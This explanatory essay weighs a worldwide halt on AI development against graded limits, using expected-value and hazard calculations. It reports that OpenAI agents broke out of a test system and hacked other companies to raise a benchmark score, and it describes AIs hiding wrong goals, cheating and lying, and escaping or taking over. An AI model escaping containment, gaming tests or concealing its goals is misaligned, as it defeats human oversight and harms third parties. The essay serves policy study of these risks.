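# Full halt or graded limits on AI development: comparing their expected value

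## The policies being compared and who defends them

Proposals for restraining the development of artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad kinds. A full halt is an enforced, worldwide stop to making general AI more capable, with no fixed end date, though people could keep using the AI they already have. Graded limits let development continue under restrictions. A government might license new models, slow the growth of computing power, order a pause when a model becomes dangerous, or cap the risk a developer may impose. The alternative to both is full speed, in which developers continue without new restrictions.

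Most of the people who argue over these policies think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. They disagree about how much each policy would reduce that danger and what its downsides would be.

The dispute became a live political issue in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of the sealed system where it was testing them, got online and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US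 government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, so a signatory need not think that a slowdown is necessary now. More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

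### What the fear is about

Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies are openly trying to build it. They train AI models with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has tended to give more capable models, and better algorithms give the same capability with less compute. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so governments may be able to measure the compute used.

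Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect it to be hard because no programmer writes a model's weights, so nobody can put a goal in by hand or say with certainty why the model made a given choice. Current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A system with the same flaws and far more ability could permanently disempower humanity, either to stop people from building rivals to it or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Once AI can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and AI might go from roughly human ability to well beyond it in months.

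In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that trial and error may not catch an AI's wrong goals in time. A clever AI might realize that its makers would consider its goals wrong, and hide them until it no longer had to.

In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Many people reject the premise that AI poses such a danger. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that superintelligence would bring anything like omnipotence. Someone who agrees with Lee has little reason to support a halt or burdensome limits, so the choice between them matters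 mainly to people who put the danger well above zero.

### The full halt in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that spells out what a full halt would involve. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the United States and China to lead, with other countries joining afterwards. Its core is a set of limits on training:

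| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These numbers are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses, based on the algorithms of mid-2025. They would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

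The limits on training depend on limits on chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move within 120 days into a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need about two years to reach the banned level, so the draft can leave small clusters alone.

The most contentious part is the restriction on research. MIRI's *Summary* lists the targets as training methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or cut the compute they need, techniques for spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The draft would put some of this work under review and prohibit the rest, because efficiency gains would weaken its limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold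 each year. If that continued, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, the most the draft would allow without approval, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

The treaty would still allow people to use existing models and developers to build narrow systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, industrial automation or self-driving cars. Its technical body could let such projects exceed the compute limits. A council of the United States and China would oversee that body and decide by consensus. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks against countries or groups that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

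The draft sets no end date, but the parties would hold a review conference every three years, and any country could leave on 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of solving its problems, experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to carry development forward. They think this could take decades. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also not be enough.

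### Licensing and threshold pauses

Under licensing, a developer needs an authority's approval to train or release a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above some compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

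Amodei's outline gives the government power over the release of models but does not cap the size of the models companies may train. It has no end date because the testing, like that of aircraft, is meant to be permanent. Amodei thinks stricter measures may be necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, which he says could happen "perhaps relatively soon". For now, he wants policy to fit the dangers that are already emerging.

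A threshold pause, also called a conditional pause, applies to development itself. Regulators test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers and continuing to run without human help. If a model reaches a set level, its developer must stop making it more capable until the developer shows that it can manage the danger. Much of the policy's appeal is that it places little burden on developers beyond the testing until a model reaches that level.

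### Four ways to pace development

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answered the open letter with *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper presents four options for rules that the US government could impose on US companies, and calls all of them tentative.

The simplest policy is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The paper presents this as a stopgap until the government can run something better.

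Minimum compute shares would let some development resume. A company might have to devote 70% of its computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with deep access to the company would check the split. Telling safety research from capabilities research is hard, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to build better models would then be helping its competitors do the same. The proposal is to start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the rule has been shown to work.

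Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get access to each model before it was used to develop its successors, and AI would take longer to become able to sabotage the research or pass its own goals on to the next model. This lag would slow progress most if AI research turned out to be speeding itself up. The authors recommend choosing either the lag or the compute shares.

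Their ideal is a risk ceiling, a legal maximum on the chance of catastrophe a company may impose in a given period. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would average their estimates and enforce the limit. The paper's example is 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together create a roughly 40% chance of catastrophe over 17 months. The paper calls the 1% limit enormously high and compares it with the aviation standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Its authors chose 1% because they doubt that the United States could do much better alone while staying ahead of China.

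The AI Futures Project is confident that the limits should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think aggressive limits would already be worthwhile, while others think they would do little or no good yet. The members hope domestic rules would grow into an international agreement, since they estimate that China would catch up about a year after the United States stopped.

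### Plan A and Plan S

The international version came first, in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down together so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, a new US administration adopts the plan in 2029, and the mechanisms for carrying it out are in place the next year. Each country can inspect the other's data centers, and companies publish their research. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), both governments then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate, in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and put large numbers of these systems to work on alignment in heavily guarded data centers. Superintelligence follows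 around 2040 if alignment is solved by then. If it is not, Rodriguez and Cox note, the pause can continue indefinitely.

The supply of chips keeps growing during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that total computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. This buildup, called a compute overhang, would allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the agreement failed.

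The same group calls an international shutdown Plan S. The version it finds most attractive stops all capability gains for at least three to five years, then allows progress toward expert-level AI and superintelligence much more slowly than Plan A does. MIRI's draft is at the stricter end of Plan S, with a halt that could last for decades.

The two families overlap. Plan A contains a pause of about five years that could become permanent. Axios' *First look* calls the plan a slowdown, while Semafor calls it a temporary pause. MIRI's treaty contains a licensing system for medium-sized training runs, and its technical body can suspend a run in which worrying abilities appear. MIRI wants superintelligence eventually, once it can be safe. The policies differ in where they set the ceiling on capabilities and what it takes to raise it. MIRI would set it below the models of 2025 and hold it there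 until experts broadly agreed that alignment was solved. Plan A would raise it on a schedule, with a long stop near the top. Amodei's licensing has no ceiling, but the government can refuse a particular model.

### The case against a halt, in three premises

Critics of a full halt argue roughly as follows.

1. Graded limits would remove most of the risk that a full halt would remove.
2. A full halt would cost far more than graded limits.
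3. The extra safety is not worth the extra cost.

If all three are true, graded limits have the higher expected value. Few people hold the argument in exactly this form.

Amodei comes close to accepting premise 1, but only for the dangers of 2026. The AI Futures Project goes further. Its members think that advancing AI carefully gives researchers better AI to study and work with, so a year under Plan A helps alignment more than a year of halted development. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they reject the premise outright, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, expects that people working on alignment with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers. He still sees some use in trying Plan A, because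 it might turn up evidence that frightens world leaders into adopting Plan S.

Hardly anyone denies that a halt sacrifices more than graded limits do, so the dispute over premise 2 is about how much more. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Alexander calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" and says it usually leads to poverty and early deaths. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks that AI frozen at its present level would still transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. If so, the losses in the early years of a halt would be smaller than they look.

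Premise 3 requires numbers, and MIRI's answer to it does not really use any. Scher and colleagues point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely than those from AI. They are appealing to consistency and do not estimate the value of removing the last few percentage points of risk. Alexander weighs the danger of AI against the danger of delaying it, since a longer delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer without AI's help. By his reasoning, a delay of decades can be worthwhile, but a delay of centuries cannot.

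According to thezvi, members of the AI Futures Project are sympathetic to a shutdown but reject Plan S because they think it would be unstable and hard to get countries to accept. This reason appears in none of the three premises. Even someone who puts safety above everything else could agree, since a halt that collapses after a few years may remove less risk than a looser agreement that lasts.

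## How the expected values are calculated

Expected value is the usual way to compare a halt's extra safety and extra drawbacks on a single scale. A policy's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The policy with the highest expected value is the best bet, though it may still turn out badly.

### The formula

Let V be the value of a good future, in which people enjoy the benefits of advanced AI and no catastrophe happens. Three other quantities depend on the policy:

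- π is the overall chance of catastrophe.
- δ is the share of V that disappears because the benefits come late.
- C is the cost of enforcement, in the same units as V.

If a catastrophe is worth zero, then

Expected value = (1 − π)(1 − δ)V − C

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the second is the share of the value that survives the delay.

Now compare a halt (H) with graded limits (G). The halt wins if

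(1 − πH)(1 − δH)V − CH > (1 − πG)(1 − δG)V − CG

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the risk terms on the left gives

(πG − πH)V > [(1 − πH)δH − (1 − πG)δG]V + (CH − CG)

The left side is the extra risk that the halt removes compared with graded limits, multiplied by the value of a good future. The right side is the extra loss from delay plus the extra loss from enforcement. Each δ is multiplied by (1 − π) because delay loses benefits only if the world avoids catastrophe.

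Setting the value of a catastrophe at zero is a choice. Someone who fears that AI could cause vast suffering would make it negative, which favors the policy with the lower π. Someone who thinks that AIs which replaced humanity might have worthwhile lives would make it positive and have less reason to accept a long delay.

### What goes into π, V and δ

A person's "P(doom)" cannot go straight into the formula, because people often quote it without saying which policy they are assuming. A figure of 20% might mean 20% if nobody regulates AI, or 20% given the regulation the speaker expects.

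*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports separate estimates for the AI Futures Project's plans by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, the project's name for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland's π is therefore 28% under Plan A and 75% under Plan D, though Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The table omits Plan S, so these estimates can be used to compare Plan A with a race but not with a halt.

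Lifland also estimates a 42% chance of a great future under Plan A and a 10% chance under Plan D. Both figures are well below the chance of avoiding a takeover, since humans could keep control of AI and still use it badly. For instance, a company or a president with an army of obedient AIs might establish a dictatorship. Dividing the chance of a great future by the chance of avoiding a takeover gives the chance that a world without a takeover turns out great, which is roughly 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it uses the same V for every policy. A fuller version would give each policy its own V or count dictatorship as a catastrophe.

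The size of δ depends mostly on what V includes. If V covers trillions of future lives, the loss from waiting a decade is tiny by comparison. If V covers only people alive now, as in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a decade is a large part of their remaining lives.

A full δ also includes the risk of other disasters during a longer delay, which Alexander raises in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, written shortly after a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Without AI, he saw a chance of more than 50% that humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. A 50% chance per century, spread evenly, is about 0.7% a year. Alexander expected most of the other dangers he listed to take generations to become acute, so an even spread probably overstates the risk during a short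 pause. Still, a δ that leaves out these dangers understates the harm of waiting.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. V is 1 and enforcement is free. Delay reduces the value of a good future by 2% under graded limits and by 10% under a halt. At Alexander's rate, and counting nothing else, those losses would correspond to delays of about three and fifteen years.

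In the first case, the chance of catastrophe is 20% at full speed, 6% under graded limits and 3% under a halt. In the second, every risk is four times as high.

| Policy | δ | π, first case | Value | π, second case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Graded limits | 2% | 6% | **0.921** | 24% | 0.745 |
| Full halt | 10% | 3% | 0.873 | 12% | **0.792** |

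Graded limits have the higher expected value in the first case, and the halt does in the second. But in both cases, graded limits remove 82% of the percentage points that a halt would remove (14 of 17 in the first case and 56 of 68 in the second).

The better policy changes because graded limits miss about 18% of the risk reduction a halt achieves, and that reduction is larger when the full-speed risk is higher. In the first case, moving from graded limits to a halt removes 3 more percentage points of risk but loses about 8 points of value to extra delay. In the second, it removes 12 more points of risk and loses about 7 points of value. The two policies have equal expected value when the full-speed risk is about 50%, at which point graded limits leave a risk of about 15% and a halt leaves about 7.5%.

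So a halt may still be the better policy even if its critics are right that graded limits would remove most of the risk and that a halt costs several times more. The choice depends on how many percentage points of risk remain under graded limits. Two people who agree on everything else in the table can still want different policies if one expects graded limits to leave a 6% risk and the other expects 24%.

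The example assumes that each policy removes the same fraction of the risk however large the risk is, which may not be true. If alignment is hard enough to make the full-speed risk 80%, the safety work that graded limits allow for might also fail more often. In that case the halt's advantage would be larger than the table shows.

### When a policy collapses

The single number π also hides the worry that a halt might not last. To bring it out, let q be the chance that the policy collapses. Then

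π = (1 − q) × (risk if the policy holds) + q × (risk if it collapses)

In the first case above, suppose a halt carries a 1% risk if it holds and the full-speed risk of 20% if it collapses. The table's figure of 3% then implies about a one-in-ten chance of collapse. If that chance were 40%, the overall risk would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.6%, which is higher than the 6% under graded limits. The halt would then be both slower and more dangerous, so raising V would not make it the better option.

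Graded limits can collapse too, so the table's 6% has to include that possibility. After a collapse, the risk may differ from what it was before the policy, because alignment research done in the meantime would lower it and a compute overhang would raise it. A policy that fails early also causes less delay than one that lasts. A careful calculation would therefore work out the expected value separately for a policy that lasts and one that collapses, then average the two.

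Most of the danger of a halt probably lies in the second branch, because people can hardly lose control of an AI that nobody has built. While the halt holds, the main worry is a secret project. Under graded limits, more of the danger lies in the first branch. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve an AI that they wrongly think is safe. He lists the breakdown of the deal second. Someone who trusts treaties more than regulators therefore has a reason to prefer a halt, whatever their overall probability of catastrophe.

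### A calculation that leaves out graded limits

One supporter of PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a pause, used an expected-value calculation to answer the objection that a pause would throw away the benefits of AI. It compares superintelligence arriving in 2034 with superintelligence arriving in 2100. The supporter assumes a 50% chance of a good outcome in 2034 and a 70% chance in 2100, since researchers would have 66 more years to work on alignment. The supporter also assumes that a good outcome is worth $10²⁶, about the yearly output of a trillion present-day Earths, and that waiting until 2100 costs $10²⁴, or 1% of that. A bad outcome loses $10¹⁸, which is too small to affect the result.

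The early date has an expected value of about $5 × 10²⁵, and the late one about $7 × 10²⁵. With V set to 1, these values are 0.50 and 0.69. The supporter concludes that no reasonable choice of numbers would reverse the result.

This calculation has some force as an argument for doing something rather than nothing. A person who values the long-run future that highly, and thinks the delay would cut the risk by 20 points, should not object to losing 1%. But the calculation compares only two options, and most critics of a halt want a third. It includes no estimate of the risk under licensing, slower scaling or threshold pauses, so it gives no basis for ranking them against a halt.

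The comparison depends on how far graded limits would reduce the risk, which the calculation does not estimate. With the same numbers, a pause until 2100 brings the risk to 30%. If graded limits caused no delay, they would beat that pause by bringing the risk below about 30.7%. Delay reduces expected value so little here that a halt would come out ahead if it were even one percentage point safer than graded limits, but it would lose if it were no safer.

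The claim that no reasonable numbers would change the answer is also too strong, even for the two options it compares. At Alexander's rate of 50% a century, there would be a 37% chance of some other disaster ruining the future before 2100. The value of waiting would then fall from 0.69 to about 0.44, below the 0.50 for going ahead in 2034. This is a harsh use of Alexander's figure, because it treats a world in steep decline as a total loss. But waiting becomes the worse option once the chance of such a loss passes about 28%. The supporter answers this kind of objection by saying that the world would probably keep getting better without superintelligence. People can reasonably disagree with that forecast about the rest of the century.

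Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers, and he did not conclude from his figures that a pause was a bad idea. He also doubted that anyone could delay AI until 2100. Even when he made drastic assumptions about cutting off the supply of computing power, the latest arrival date he could get was about 2070.

### A policy and a campaign for it

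Everything so far gives the value of a policy that governments have adopted. An activist or a donor has a different decision to make, because their effort only changes the chance of adoption. Roughly,

Value of a campaign = (increase in the chance of adoption) × (value of the policy − value of what would happen otherwise) − cost of the campaign

The best policy can be a poor choice to campaign for if nobody can change how likely it is to be adopted. To decide where effort should go, Greenblatt (2025) therefore weighs the risk of AI takeover under each plan together with the probability of that plan. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of takeover under a plan with strong international cooperation and a 75% risk if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort at safety.

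According to 80,000 Hours, the people behind Plan A give it "or something like it" a 5–20% chance of happening. Hamamoto reports that five of them give Plan A a 3–15% chance and Plan D, a race, a 25–50% chance. All five consider Plan D the most likely path. The two ranges for Plan A may differ partly because the estimates were made at different times. In an August 2026 Lawfare interview, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test system. Kokotajlo did not dispute this.

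Such odds are not an argument against Plan A as a policy. They also do not settle whether to campaign for it, because a campaign's value depends on how much it can change the odds. If a plan has a 10% chance of being adopted, a well-timed campaign might double that chance, or lobbying might not change it at all.

In the second case of the invented example, the halt is the better policy, with a gain over full speed of 0.592 against 0.545 for graded limits. These gains are so close that a campaigner should work for graded limits if the same effort would raise their chances by even a tenth more than it would raise the halt's. In the first case, graded limits are the better policy, with a gain of 0.121 against 0.073 for the halt. Campaigning for the halt would still be worth more if the same effort raised its chances by at least two-thirds more than it would raise those of graded limits.

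Those figures assume the alternative is full-speed development. If governments were going to adopt graded limits anyway, persuading them to order a halt instead would make things worse in the first case and gain only 0.047 in the second.

So it matters which policy is easier to achieve, and some defenders of a shutdown think theirs is. Their simple rule is that nobody trains a new AI until there is very strong agreement that it is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep deciding which advances are safe, under constant pressure to approve the next one, and nobody has shown that they could tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Supporters of a shutdown also point out that the world has managed to leave human cloning alone. The comparison is imperfect, because companies never stood to earn trillions of dollars from cloning.

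*AI 2040* accepts part of this. Hamamoto reports that its team considers Plan S simpler and therefore harder for well-meaning but inexpert regulators to botch. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable. He does not think anybody really knows what will be politically possible in a few years, least of all people in Washington, who are good at judging what is possible now. Nobody on the team seems to have given a separate number for Plan S. Hamamoto reports that their table of odds counts it under "Other".

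Kokotajlo has some evidence that governments might turn to a halt under pressure. His group has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In a fair number of them, though not most, the United States and China agree to shut AI down, often after an AI has escaped. By then it is usually too late. War games show what the players imagine governments would do, which is weak evidence about real governments. But they point to a problem with treating adoption as a yes or no, because a halt that begins after an AI has escaped leaves a much higher π than the same halt a year earlier. A campaign that only brings the date forward could therefore be worth a great deal.

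Campaigns also affect policies other than the one they name. In 2023 thousands of people, including many AI scientists, signed an open letter asking companies to pause their largest AI experiments for six months. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the organizers of that year's debate could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. People had signed to show support for one of the stronger or more careful proposals that the letter fell between. If a demand for a halt works in the same way, much of its value may come from making graded limits more likely, and a formula that credits each campaign only with its own policy would leave that value out.

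## How much risk slower development removes

Critics of a full halt say that graded limits would remove most of the risk that a halt would. Checking this claim requires estimating the risk under each policy. Nobody can measure that risk, so the published figures are judgments, and the most detailed ones come from a small group of forecasters.

### Estimates for each policy

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 paper on pacing works through an example, using made-up numbers to illustrate the group's method. The example runs from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder, to AI that beats the top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, developers get from the first point to the second in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With a US risk ceiling, the chance falls to about 40% and the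 United States still stays ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

Estimates for international plans are lower. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts scenarios by how much political will exists and how much time it gives developers for safety work. Strong international cooperation, the scenario behind Greenblatt's 7% estimate, gives them about ten years. If only the US government acts, they get one to three years. A leading company acting alone can use its lead of two to nine months. With even less political will, a small team does the work with little computing power.

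| Forecaster | Risk with little or no restraint | Risk under graded limits | The limits in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (example) | 75% | About 40% | A US risk ceiling, with about a year before China catches up |
| Lifland | 75% | 28% | Plan A |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% | About 15% | Plan A |
| Greenblatt | 75% | 7% | International cooperation and ten years of safety work |

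None of the four seems to have given a figure for a full halt, but a halt can remove at most all of the risk, so we can still use the table to test the critics' premise. On these numbers, a US risk ceiling removes a little under half of the full-speed risk, and an international slowdown removes between about 60% and 90% of it. The premise therefore holds up well if the limits are international but is doubtful if they are American only. Even with an international slowdown, the remaining risk runs from 7% to 28%, which is still a lot for a halt to remove.

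The agreement at 75% is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters were unconnected. Lifland and Kokotajlo work together, and thezvi counts Greenblatt among the people behind Plan A. They do have good forecasting records, as thezvi points out. Greenblatt, for example, came second out of 413 entrants in predicting AI progress in 2025. These records are a reason to take their views on timing seriously, but nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers.

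The low figures also assume that people carry out the plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world would probably solve alignment if it did Plan A "really well", but that overall he does not expect it to solve these problems in time. Greenblatt is less worried about execution. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he says Plan A would work reasonably well even if governments adopted only part of it or did it badly, because verification and transparency help a lot on their own.

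Some supporters of a halt reject the estimates. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the big labs continue roughly as they have. The commenter thought that regulating the research while letting it continue would barely lower that chance, because researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on data centers would not cover. The commenter admitted to only skimming the scenario, which does include measures to slow algorithmic progress, and someone else replied that about 90% of such progress depends on large-scale computing. Still, one of the scenario's authors called the preference for a shutdown reasonable and said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

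Published guesses about the value of a one-year delay differ widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimated that it would reduce AI risk by about 1%. The delay was still worthwhile, since an extra year's exposure to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters adds only about 0.0001% risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, roughly a year of extra time lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since the later estimate places the extra year in the middle of takeoff, when researchers have advanced AI to study and to help them.

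Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Developers may have to stop several times along the way, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safe AI may also take longer to build than unsafe AI. He thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if humans did all the research, but a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might need only a few years. The benefit of slowing down therefore depends on how much researchers learn in the extra time.

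### Why slowing down can add risk

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models that unknown mathematically in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan uses the 18-month period from the AI Futures Project's example to calculate how different rules would change the risk.

The basic quantity is the hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened already. If the monthly hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, and so about an 11% chance of a catastrophe that year. A total of 1.386 gives a 75% chance.

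The danger has two parts, which Bostrom first distinguished. State hazard is the danger per month of operating a model at a given level of capability. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability developers gain, regardless of how long they take. Gan compares the two hazards to those of climbing a mountain, where every day spent in thin air is dangerous and so is every stretch where a climber might fall.

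Let F be capability, running from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the top-expert level. Then

Hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and pace is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from both sources.

Suppose developers slow down and learn nothing, so that S stays at zero. They spend more months at every level of capability, which adds state hazard. They still pass through the same levels, so the total step hazard does not change and the overall risk rises. In Gan's scenario, state and step hazard each contribute about 0.69 at full speed. If developers took twice as long at every level, the state hazard would double, the total hazard would reach 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%. Slowing down helps only if safety research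 done in the extra time reduces risk by more than the added state hazard increases it.

This accounting comes from Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), which, as Gan describes it, separates the risk that builds up with time from the risk that builds up with progress. The conclusion assumes that a given step is equally dangerous whether developers rush it or take it slowly, which many supporters of a slowdown would dispute. Gan cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner for the alternative, in which the monthly hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. Slowing down would then make each step safer even if nobody learned anything, and the case for restraint would be stronger than the model suggests.

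### What a month of safety research is worth

Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research lowers the danger of later models. Nobody has measured it, so Gan calculates how productive safety research would have to be for a risk ceiling to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, as the AI Futures Project guesses it would.

Gan represents the risk ceiling as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5% of computing power. Total hazard has to fall from 1.386 to 0.511. Waiting a year at the Automated Coder adds only 0.018, because that model is not yet very dangerous. The year's research must therefore reduce all later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, about 36% of its original level, which means cutting it by 8.3% each month.

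So the 8.3% figure, which Gan calls the fitted productivity, is the AI Futures Project's guess in another form and cannot be evidence that the guess was right. The AI Futures Project also did not describe its ceiling as a pause at the start. Gan presents the scenario's numbers as the consequences of someone else's judgments.

The figure also fits poorly with Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, which delays superintelligence by about ten years. Putting ten years into Gan's equation instead of one gives a risk of less than 3%, while Kokotajlo's estimate is 15%. The equation would give 15% if research removed only about 2.4% of later hazard a month. Safety research may slow down once people have made the easy discoveries, or much of the 15% may come from problems that research does not fix, such as a regulator approving the wrong AI. In either case, the rate of 8.3% a month can't be assumed to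 continue for a decade.

Amodei argued in September 2026 that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism, but a regulator cannot base a rule on it.

### Learning first, then developing as usual

Suppose a government promises to keep risk under a ceiling and to let no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late. Gan sets the ceiling at a total monthly hazard of 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The limit on delay is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Can the government keep both promises?

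At full speed, developers exceed the ceiling after 13 months. AI speeds up the research that produces its successors, so they cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which account for three-quarters of the total danger. By the end the hazard is 1.20 a month, which would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted for another month.

In Gan's main proposal, learn-then-replay, developers devote all their computing power to safety research for up to a year and make no model more capable. Then they follow the same path they would have followed at full speed, only later. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has quadrupled. Developers can then reproduce the original research with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, which leaves seven-eighths for more safety research.

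If the productivity of safety research is 0.69 times its fitted value, this policy just keeps the hazard under the ceiling, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 2% at the fitted value. Customers get no AI services until the whole process ends in month 30. Over five years, they lose only 13% of the value of those services, because services grow so fast that most of the five-year total comes near the end.

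A government that could rule out productivity below the fitted value could require less. In the version of the policy that then loses the least value, developers do only safety research for 7.5 months, then put 21% of their computing power into capabilities, 40% into safety and 39% into serving customers. This loses 4.1% of the five-year value of AI services, although customers still lose about half of the two-year value. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%, because developers do only as much safety research as they need to meet the ceiling.

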